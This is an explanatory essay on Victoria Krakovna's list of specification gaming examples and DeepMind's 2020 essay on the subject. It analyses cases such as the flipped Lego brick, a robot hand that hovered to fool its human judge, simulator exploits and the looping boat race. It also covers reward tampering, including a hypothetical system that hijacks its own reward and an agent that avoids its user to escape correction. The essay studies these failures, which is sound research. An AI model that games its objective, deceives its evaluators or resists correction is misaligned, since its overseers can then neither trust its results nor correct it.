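# Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples and DeepMind's 2020 essay on it

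## What is the list, and what kind of evidence does it give?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. On 2 April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published a spreadsheet of cases in which AI systems had done this. In a short blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), she introduced the spreadsheet and invited readers to send in more cases. On 21 April 2020 Krakovna, Uesato and seven DeepMind colleagues published *Specification gaming* (2020), an essay that draws on the spreadsheet to discuss why such behaviour happens and what might prevent it. People still use the collection. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) treats the DeepMind researchers' examples as the early stage of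 a problem that has since grown more serious.

Most of the cases come from two ways of getting a computer to find its own solution to a problem. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, tries out actions, receives a number in return (the reward), and gradually shifts towards whatever brings in more. The reward function is the rule that assigns the number. Szepesvari (2018), in *Why you should work on reinforcement learning*, writes the goal as maximising the expected value of

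R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, a fixed number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. What the designer wanted enters that sum only through R. If R leaves something out, the agent has nowhere else to find it.

An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate design in a population on a fitness measure, then replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers. The fitness measure has to include everything the designer wanted.

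One example on the list is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner posts on Twitter as Custard Smingleigh. The owner connected a neural network to it, hoping it would learn to move around without bumping into things. The reward went up with speed and down whenever the bumper sensors detected a hit. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back.

### Where the examples came from

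Krakovna's spreadsheet began as a merger of other people's collections, including one by Gwern Branwen, who writes long research essays online. For decades writers on AI have told the story of an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Branwen spent years looking for the original source and concluded, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, that it probably never happened. Branwen wanted people to use real cases instead, and thought the most important were those in which the reward function itself was wrong, because better data can't fix that. The essay therefore ends with the examples Branwen could find or recall and a request for more. Branwen knew of only one comprehensive collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered anecdotes from researchers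 who work with evolutionary algorithms and artificial life.

Other people had also collected examples. Irpan (2018) used some in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a critique of the method published that February. Catherine Olsson had a list, and so did Stuart Armstrong, whose *Examples of AI's behaving badly* appeared on the forum LessWrong. The term "specification gaming" was not yet settled. A few months earlier, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had called the problem "reward gaming" in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Krakovna helped to write and which presents a set of small test environments. "Specification gaming" is the broader term because it also covers evolutionary algorithms, which have a fitness measure instead of a reward.

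In a later retrospective on LessWrong, Krakovna credited the people who compiled these lists, and those who used her submission form, with the hard work of finding and summarising examples. The credits in the spreadsheet support this. A copy in a public code repository, named *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Of these, 14 credit Lehman and colleagues or cite their paper as the original source, ten credit Branwen, and two each credit Irpan and Olsson. Jan Leike, then a colleague at DeepMind, supplied five, and anonymous users of the form supplied four.

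Krakovna's role was to put the examples into a common format, tidy the summaries and decide which ones to include. In her post, she concedes that specification gaming is a "somewhat vague category" and limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In the retrospective, she also excludes behaviour that is merely surprising.

An entry about Tetris shows how fine that line can be. PlayFun, a program by Tom Murphy, starts from a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game. It works out which numbers in the console's memory tend to rise as the person plays, then searches for button presses that make those numbers rise. In Tetris, by Murphy's account, it stacked the pieces worse than random play would have, and it never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and stayed there. The list includes the pause but not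 the bad stacking, which seems right, since the stacking looks like poor play rather than a hack. But Murphy suspected that the stacking came from the objective too, because placing a piece earns a few points wherever it lands, so placing pieces fast counted as progress. Another curator applying the same test might have included both.

### Growth and contents

The spreadsheet had 30 entries at launch. By the time Krakovna wrote her retrospective, for a LessWrong review of 2018 posts whose results came out on 24 January 2020, readers had added 20 more through the form. That April Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. Then it slowed. The repository copy, which dates from April 2024 at the latest, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. (Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, a reference page about the list, has "hundreds of examples", which is several times too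 many.)

Krakovna later reworked the descriptions with help from Peter Vamplew, whose line-following Lego robot is one of the cases. The repository copy predates this change and has eight columns: a title, a free-text description, a video or image, the authors, the original source, a link to that source, the person or list that supplied the case, and a link for that. The newer format splits each description into the intended goal, the behaviour, and the misspecified goal. In the entry on GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolving changes to them, the intended goal was to fix a program that sorts a list. The misspecified goal was an output in sorted order, and the behaviour was to make the program output an empty list, which counts as sorted.

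The oldest cases come from Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's discovery program of the early 1980s. Eurisko gave each of its concepts a score for its worth, and one of its rules gained credit by finding the highest-scoring concepts and adding its own name as their author. Roughly sorted, 21 of the 62 entries in the repository copy come from games and another 21 from simulated bodies, robots and creatures. Six involve a learned judge of success, usually a reward model (a network that learns from human judgments which behaviour people prefer and then serves as the reward function). Four involve physical hardware, including the Roomba. The other ten include neural networks that evolved to separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones by relying on the alternating order in which the two kinds arrived.

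Only one entry concerns text. In 2019, researchers tuning a language model on human preferences introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent obscenities.

That balance shifted in the newer version. A third-party copy of it, which its owner filed under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation* and may have abridged, has 69 entries, the latest from 2023. Nine are new, and six of those are about language models, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening a user and Meta's Galactica, a model for scientists, making up papers. The language model entries fit Krakovna's test less well. The copy lists Bing's misspecified goal as "output the most likely next word", and it is hard to see a threat as a clever way of scoring well on that. The threat looks more like an ordinary failure of a system whose training objective was never very close to what its makers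 wanted.

### The argument from fifty loopholes

Krakovna estimated in her retrospective that she had spent about ten hours in total on the list, and she was surprised by how much people used it. She thought it spread because it was fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. People posted their favourite entries on Twitter, and contributors felt some ownership of the list. She wondered whether there were other easy and useful projects in the safety field that nobody had taken on.

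LessWrong users also valued the list for its real examples. One recalled having to make up examples on the spot when explaining AI risk, unsure whether any of them had ever happened. Another, in a comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, valued the list as a "proof of concept" of something going wrong. Forum posts were still linking to the list in July 2026.

Krakovna's main argument for a long list is that people shown a single case, she wrote, tend to answer that you can just close the loophole. That answer is harder to give to fifty cases, because any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight and fifty are "much less so". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* makes the same point about hindsight. Anyone can laugh at the mistake in the reward once the hack has appeared, but beforehand the designer thought it was common sense that the hack wouldn't happen.

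The list is a good argument against overconfidence, because dozens of teams, many of them expert, failed to see what their own objectives allowed. It is weaker evidence that patching fails, because the fifty loopholes are spread over nearly as many tasks, and one patch may have been enough for most of those tasks. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, for instance, some agents learned to grab a box and run away with it indefinitely, and a penalty for leaving the play area apparently stopped this.

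Cases where somebody closed a loophole and the system found another would better support Krakovna's conclusion. Twenty of them would support it more than the list's other sixty examples do. The list has at least one. A researcher wanted to limit how fast digital organisms (small self-copying programs) replicated, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" in it. He then randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test.

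### How far the entries can be trusted

The list shows that specification gaming happens across very different methods and tasks. One solid case would be enough to show that it happens at all, but the range of cases in a long list rules out the idea that the problem lies in one algorithm or one badly written simulator.

The list does not show how often specification gaming happens. Krakovna and colleagues write that these behaviours "are common" and cite the sixty or so examples in the same sentence, but nobody recorded the training runs in which the agent did the task as intended. From the list alone, the rate could be one project in five or one in five thousand.

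Readers also can't infer a trend over time from the list. More than half of the entries in the repository copy date from 2017 to 2019, and only one is later, probably because of when people were collecting examples rather than when specification gaming occurred. The 62 entries come from about 50 separate sources, so they are less independent than the total suggests. Three come from Karl Sims's 1994 work on evolved virtual creatures, three from a single paper on learning rewards for Atari games, and three from PlayFun.

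If the list spread partly because its examples are fun, people probably also favoured fun examples when sending them in, and were less likely to report a system that inflates its score by two per cent in some tedious way. Irpan acknowledged another source of selection: his post relied heavily on papers from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI because he saw that work most, and he apologised for what he was surely missing. Both kinds of selection distort the picture of what gaming typically looks like, but they do not mean that the list exaggerates how much gaming there is. The list also cannot include gaming that nobody noticed, which safety researchers would most like to know about.

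The list's sources vary in quality. The source for the Roomba story is a tweet. The story is missing from the copy of the newer version, and either Krakovna or the copier may have removed it. Another entry describes a genetic algorithm for classifying images that inferred the labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive. Its source is a comment on the discussion site Hacker News, under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees.

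Even an entry that cites a published paper can have the same weakness. One entry describes a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball to collect a reward for touching it, and cites a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* traces the story further back, to a personal communication from David Andre and Astro Teller to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Details also change in retelling. Armstrong describes a simulated bicycle riding in tiny circles near its starting point, while in the spreadsheet it circles the goal, though both cite the same 1998 paper. Another entry may not be specification gaming at all. Computer-controlled ships in the game *Elite Dangerous* acquired extremely powerful weapons, apparently through a networking fault, and the entry names no objective that they were exploiting.

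The central claim doesn't depend on the entries that cite tweets, videos, blog posts and magazine articles, because about forty others cite a research paper. Irpan asked readers who wanted to use an example from his post to cite the paper it came from. That is good advice for the spreadsheet too, and its columns make the advice easy to follow.

A reader commented under Krakovna's blog post that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to violate it by keeping to the letter of the request. The reader is right that most of the entries don't involve such a decision, since a system like an evolved circuit doesn't know what anyone intended. The definition of specification gaming still applies to these entries because it concerns only the difference between the stated objective and the intended outcome, not what the system knows.

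The descriptions are more open to criticism because some attribute intent to the systems. In the repository copy, a robot hand "pretends to grasp" an object, and PlayFun "deliberately dies" in the game *Bubble Bobble* to reappear elsewhere. Murphy had written only that losing a life looked like a fast way of getting to the corner. The newer format is better in this respect because it places the fault in the designer's written goal, but even in the copy of that version, the robot hand has "tricked" its evaluator.

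## What happened in the Lego, robot hand and simulated physics cases?

### The Lego brick

The Lego case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov, Heess and colleagues successfully trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds (150 steps of 50 milliseconds). An arm that moves at random will almost never stack a brick in that time, so an agent rewarded only for stacking has nothing to learn from, and in the experiments it made no progress. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress, a technique called reward shaping.

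The published rewards were 0.125 for having the fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for having the bricks stacked. The agent collected each reward at every step while its condition held. Popov and colleagues treat an average total above 100 as reliable stacking, which would be impossible if the reward for stacking came only once. The 0.25 was the reward for grasping, and the researchers noted beside it that the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it. But that depends on which point on the brick is measured. In one version they measured from the wrong point, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over without picking it up.

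The published reward values suggest that stacking the brick would have earned more than flipping it, although Popov and colleagues do not say whether those values applied in the run that failed. An agent that flips the brick at step 20 and leaves it there collects 0.25 for each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5. An agent that stacks the brick at step 50 collects 1 for each of the remaining 100 steps, or 100, plus a few points for holding the brick on the way. Even a stack at step 117 would earn slightly more than the flip. If the values were the same in the failed run, the agent flipped the brick because flipping was easy to find, while stacking takes a grasp, a lift, an alignment and a release, in that order. In that case, an agent that explored better would have stacked the brick under the same faulty reward.

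Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, correctly describes the Lego agent's reward as given for getting the bottom face of the brick above a threshold. The 2020 essay describes a reward "for the height of the bottom face", which reads as if higher were better. One LessWrong reader took it that way and asked why the agent had not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would raise the bottom face even higher. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, and that she would correct the description. With a fixed reward, stacking the brick upside down would take much more work and earn the same 0.25.

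Popov and colleagues mention two more unexpected failures, both with less obvious causes than a wrong measuring point. In one, the arm learned from the reaching and grasping rewards to grip the brick in a way that was useless for stacking. In the other, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. At the published values, a few steps of stacking would have made up for the reward lost in a short gap, but an agent that learns by trying small variations on its current behavior runs into the loss first.

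The researchers do not describe how they fixed the flip, though presumably they only had to measure from the right point. Getting the arm to stack took more work. One solution was to add more shaping rewards, one that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and another that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried that brick towards the second. Of the four reward functions they tried from the normal starting position, only the one with these extra terms led to stacking.

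Their other solution dropped shaping and rewarded only stacking, so flipping the brick earned nothing. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by a previously trained agent, so the goal was often close. Every agent they trained this way learned the task within a million steps, which is less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. However, this method requires a person or program that can already do the task. In a final test from 1,000 random starting positions, the trained arm stacked the brick 95.5% of the time.

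### The robot hand

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to write down as a reward function. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing one for a simulated backflip, but got a more elegant flip by having a person choose between video clips for less than an hour, according to the company's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017). The robot hand example is from the same post, and its reward function also came from human choices.

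Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell". A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number r̂ to each moment of a clip. The sums of these numbers then predict which clip the person will choose:

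P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

Here Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the totals for the two clips. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts a choice from the gap between two totals, much as chess ratings predict who will win. If the totals are equal, the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by 2, the chance is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the 88% to 84%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people have made. Meanwhile the agent learns to collect as much r̂ as it can, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour.

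In OpenAI's grasping task, the person judged the robot hand from a single camera view, in which depth is hard to see. A hand hovering between the camera and the object can look the same as one grasping it. If the person compares a hovering hand with one that is nowhere near the object, they pick the hovering hand, and the reward for hovering goes up. If they compare it with a real grasp, they call it a tie. The formula fits a tie best when the total rewards are equal, so the reward model learns to give both the same reward. Hovering is much easier than grasping, so the agent learned to hover.

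The reward model was trained to predict what the person would choose, and it may have done that perfectly. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, the model's input is the robot's observations and actions, not the clip the person watches. If the grasping task had the same set-up, the model may well have had enough information to tell a hover from a grasp. But it was trained on the choices of a person who couldn't tell them apart.

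OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so the person could judge depth more easily. More comparisons from the same camera without those lines would only have reinforced the mistake. The post reports that the lines fixed the problem, but gives no success rates from before or after.

The list wrongly credits the robot hand to Christiano and colleagues' paper, though it correctly links to OpenAI's post. The paper covers eight simulated robotics tasks, seven Atari games and a few new behaviours such as the backflip, and none of them involves grasping.

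The paper does have a case of its own, which is also on the list. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain why in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's companion post. When the comparisons stop, the agent keeps exploring and gets into situations that nobody has judged. If the reward model's estimate of what those situations are worth is too high, the agent learns to seek them out.

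Leike and colleagues describe this as what happens when human feedback ends too early. In these Atari tests, however, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so human error was not the cause. The comparisons were all correct, but the reward model still went wrong in situations they didn't cover. More comparisons do help here, unlike with the robot hand. The standard version of the method collects them throughout training, at a falling rate, so that the judge can prefer a clip in which the agent scores to one in which it only returns the ball.

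### Simulated physics

The essay's example of a simulator bug, from a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet, is a robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In the list's version, one leg clips into the other, so that the two solid legs partly overlap, and the creature slides on "phantom forces" caused by a quirk of Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games. A real robot couldn't do this, although the word "hooked" makes it sound possible.

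A case with soft robots shows how such forces can arise. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved robots made of small cubes, some of which swelled and shrank like muscles. A robot's fitness was the distance its centre of mass moved over ten of these cycles. The list cites this paper for the exploit, but the story is in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. Its co-authors include Cheney and the researchers behind the other evolved creatures and the aircraft case below, so the accounts are first-hand, although some were written more than twenty years after the event.

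A physics simulator moves its world forward in small steps and checks for collisions after each one. To save computing time, this one took longer steps for robots with fewer cubes, which it estimated were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cubes. During a long step, the lowest cubes could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them upwards to correct the error. These pushes gave the robots energy that their muscles had not supplied, and the robots vibrated quickly across the ground. To stop this, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator calculated step length. Code Bullet's phantom forces may have a similar cause, since a physics engine will usually push overlapping legs apart.

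Karl Sims had met the same kind of problem two decades earlier. His *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) showed creatures built from blocks that had evolved to swim, walk, jump or follow a light. Outtakes called "Virtual Creature Bloopers" show cheating methods that nobody expected.

Some of the swimmers cheated by twitching. Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The errors are tiny for slow movements but grow quickly for fast ones. Take a body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. Under Euler's method, each step multiplies the energy of the swing by

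1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the part swings. If ωh is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1% to the energy. If the part swings ten times as fast, every single step adds 1%, and after a hundred steps the part has 2.7 times the energy it started with. Lehman and colleagues report that creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly and used the free energy to travel through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator that Sims described in print used a more careful method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step.

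In the jumping runs, creatures found an error in the collision code. They could throw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, which the list calls "clapping". Sims fixed these bugs, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. He warned that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error, and considered this an amusing but not very practical way to debug a simulator.

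Sims's falling creatures usually appear next to these cases, but they exploited a flaw in the fitness measure, not a bug in the simulator. Sims measured a creature's fitness on land as its average speed during ten simulated seconds. Creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and falling turns it into speed, as it would in the real world. Sims fixed the problem by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled as low as it would go, and only then starting to measure.

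Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, at first scoring each one by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that scored well by standing still. To close this loophole, Krcah switched to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but the winners had found a second loophole. They were long poles with a few heavy blocks on top, and they kicked off and fell head first, so that the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

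The list's entry starts with the second measure and leaves out the towers, so readers can't tell that the somersaults followed a failed attempt to fix the first measure. Sims had scored jumps by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at the moment, a somersault gains nothing, because the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air. So Sims may already have had a good measure that differed from Krcah's by only one word.

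Lehman and colleagues describe another case in which the first fix failed. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next results violated a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

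The program in the aircraft case controls braking, although the list describes it as one "for landing aircraft". In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway (Lehman and colleagues describe it as an aircraft carrier). The aircraft catches a cable, and the program decides how hard to brake the two drums that hold the cable. The program had to stop aircraft weighing 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, without overloading the brakes, the aircraft or the pilot.

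Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. By Lehman and colleagues' account, the programs had found an overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero, like the odometer of an old car. The programs produced such enormous forces that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, and a perfect score. (The anecdote's title calls this a "floating point overflow", which normally gives infinity, not zero, so the details of the arithmetic may have been different.)

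Feldt noticed because the results were too good for such a hard problem, and suspected the simulator after finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. With more plausible scores, the flaw might have gone unnoticed. The project aimed to produce many different programs for the same job, 80 in the 1998 experiment, so that they would not all fail in the same way. But they all evolved in the same evaluation environment, which Feldt called "a single point of failure".

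## What does the 2020 essay argue, and what remedies does it propose?

Feldt's braking programs would have been useless on a runway, but they showed that his evolutionary algorithm was good at finding high scores. Krakovna and colleagues start by explaining that exploiting a loophole can be a success or a failure, depending on what people want from the agent. People who develop learning algorithms want agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. They use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve hard problems, so it doesn't matter if the agent wins through a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. Someone who wants a brick stacked sees the same behaviour as a failure. Krakovna and colleagues blame this failure on the task specification "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm". They use "task specification" broadly, to include the reward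 function, the training environment and any auxiliary rewards.

The same inventiveness can also produce solutions the designer welcomes. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, astonished experts with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped Lego brick at the other, and admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 DeepMind research plan, had already given this as the reason loopholes are hard to deal with.

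Leike and colleagues describe the difficulty from the agent's perspective. In one of their test environments, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look that way by putting a bucket over its head. The agent cannot learn from the reward that the bucket is worse than turning on a sprinkler, which the designer would welcome.

Cases at either end of the spectrum are easy to judge. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a strange move that wins is a good move, and a brick on its back is plainly not a stack. Cases in the middle are harder. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks to play Atari games. In Qbert, one network stopped advancing through the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform, and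 the enemy followed. It lost a life each time, but the kill earned enough points for a new one. The trick breaks no rule, and a person playing for a high score might be proud of it. Whether it is gaming depends on whether the designer wanted points or finished levels.

Krakovna and colleagues' main warning is that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. If a specification is slightly wrong, a poor algorithm may miss the loophole and end up close to the intended behaviour, while a very good one finds it. They cite no experiment for this, and the Lego case may even be a counterexample, since better exploration might have led to a proper stack. Leike and colleagues give a better reason. An agent that copes badly with a changed environment loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve, but it loses no reward when the reward function is faulty, so it has no incentive to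 correct the fault.

### The boat race and reward shaping

The first cause of specification gaming that the essay discusses is badly designed reward shaping, which it illustrates with a boat race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim of the game CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim.

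The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit, and drove its boat in a large circle, timed to hit each one as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average. Each circle adds the same number of points, so the total grows for as long as the boat keeps circling.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Let Φ be any function that gives each state of the environment a number, called its potential. A natural choice is an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

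F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Take γ = 1 and a loop from state A to B to C and back to A. The extra rewards add up to

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once over a closed loop, so a loop of any length earns zero. The agent gains reward by approaching the goal and loses the same amount when it retreats. Under such a scheme, the boat would have earned nothing extra for circling back to its old position with all three targets standing again.

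If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the extra rewards over an endless run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That total is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the best behaviour in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who know something about how the environment responds to actions.

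Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did under the original rewards.

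The example is based on the bicycle experiment on Krakovna's list. Klassen quotes the original paper, in which Randløv and Alstrøm explain that heading for the goal earned the agent a reward, while heading away from it cost nothing. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Armstrong, not the spreadsheet, was therefore right about where it circled, although the circles were not tiny.

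The boat example fits the theory less well than the bicycle example. OpenAI's researchers used the game's score as the whole objective, rather than adding shaping to a reward for finishing the race. If they had replaced the score with only a potential-based reward, every way of driving would have earned the same discounted total over a long enough run, so the reward would not have favored racing.

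Leike and colleagues' toy version of the race has the same difficulty. The boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Both algorithms they tried learned to step back and forth on one tile, which earns as much as driving around the track. They correctly point out that this reward is not potential-based. But a lap is also a closed loop, so a potential that depended only on the boat's position would give no net reward for laps either. The designer would still have to reward laps separately.

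### Broad outcomes, faulty judges and false assumptions

Even without shaping, it is hard to specify the final outcome. Krakovna and colleagues use the Lego brick as their example. A fuller specification, they suggest, would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. It is easy to leave out one of these conditions. Their own version might still accept a brick that the arm holds in place and never lets go. (The two examples would fit better the other way round, since the Lego agent was exploiting a shaping reward for grasping, while the boat's score was its whole objective.)

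The essay's alternative is to learn the reward function from human feedback. This can fail if the person misjudges what they see, as with the robot hand, or if the reward model generalises badly. Krakovna and colleagues recommend giving further feedback to correct the agent when it exploits the model's errors. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which volleyed endlessly, supports this advice. So does an experiment that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces from another paper. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train an Atari agent from scratch. The model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's real score in the game plummeted.

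Further feedback would not have helped with the robot hand, though. According to the 2018 research plan, a better reward model could in principle prevent this kind of gaming, but uncertainty about whether it would in practice is "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the simulator examples illustrate a problem that could also arise in the real world, though they expect readers to find them amusing but irrelevant because the real world has no simulator bugs. The underlying problem is that an agent can exploit a designer's false assumptions, as the walking robot did with an assumption about the simulated physics. Someone who designs a system to optimise real traffic might likewise assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, when a clever enough agent could find one. Designers rarely state such assumptions,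 because the details never occurred to them, and complex tasks leave room for more of them.

This answer is good in principle, but the traffic system is hypothetical and the essay gives no real example. An agent in a simulator can also fail millions of times with little consequence before it happens to find a bug, whereas a traffic system would have to be capable enough to find the flaw in far fewer attempts.

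### Reward tampering

The essay also discusses the assumption that an agent cannot affect its specification. This holds in a sealed simulation but not in the real world, where a specification always exists somewhere physical, such as a reward function on a computer or preferences in a person's head, and the agent may be able to change it. A traffic system, for example, could earn a high reward by giving people useful directions, or by nudging them to choose destinations that are easier to reach. Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between the two from the system's side. In their more extreme example, a very advanced system hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its reward to a high value.

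Krakovna had already tried to separate gaming from tampering in her retrospective on the list. She defines gaming as exploiting a reward function with a faulty design, and tampering as exploiting one that has a faulty implementation or that the agent can reach from inside its environment. The boat race is gaming, because the score was the wrong thing to reward. Her example of tampering is a bug in Qbert, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues' algorithm also found. The network finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink and the network quickly gained close to a million points (Krakovna writes "millions"). The researchers did not know why. In 22 of 30 test games, the same network failed to trigger the bug and scored poorly.

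"Tampering" is a strong word for this, since the network only moved around in the game and the game's faulty code awarded the points. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the word more narrowly, for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and exclude gaming. Krakovna noted that nobody had a real example of an agent taking control of its reward channel, which seemed to her different in kind from exploiting a bug. The essay, published a few months later, treats bugs as false assumptions and reserves "tampering" for interference with the objective.

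The distinction matters because the solutions may differ. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, gaming calls for a more accurate reward model, while tampering may call for more secure software and hardware. By that test, Krakovna's view of Qbert is reasonable, because stopping the exploit means fixing the game's code.

### What the essay proposes

Krakovna and colleagues end the essay with three challenges. Designers have to capture the human concept of a task in a reward function. They have to avoid mistaken assumptions about the domain, or build agents that correct such mistakes instead of exploiting them. And they have to prevent reward tampering.

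For the first challenge, the essay proposes fuller specifications and learning from human feedback, with an example of each. It covers the other two in much less detail. It raises the idea of agents that correct false assumptions only as a question and proposes no method. For agents with no incentive to tamper, it includes only a passing mention of "agent incentive design" and a box in a diagram.

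The reward tampering paper, which three of the essay's authors wrote with Marcus Hutter, gives more detail. They first released it eight months before the essay and later revised it. In its main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and is corrected only if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement learning agent does best by setting both to +1 and collecting everything.

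Everitt and colleagues' first solution is an agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate all its plans, so changing the function no longer makes a plan look better. But if the agent takes into account that a new function would change its later actions, it will protect the current one by avoiding the user, and it keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its later actions will still follow the current function, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Their other solution is an agent that treats the right reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. If this agent knows it can trust the user, it goes to the user first.

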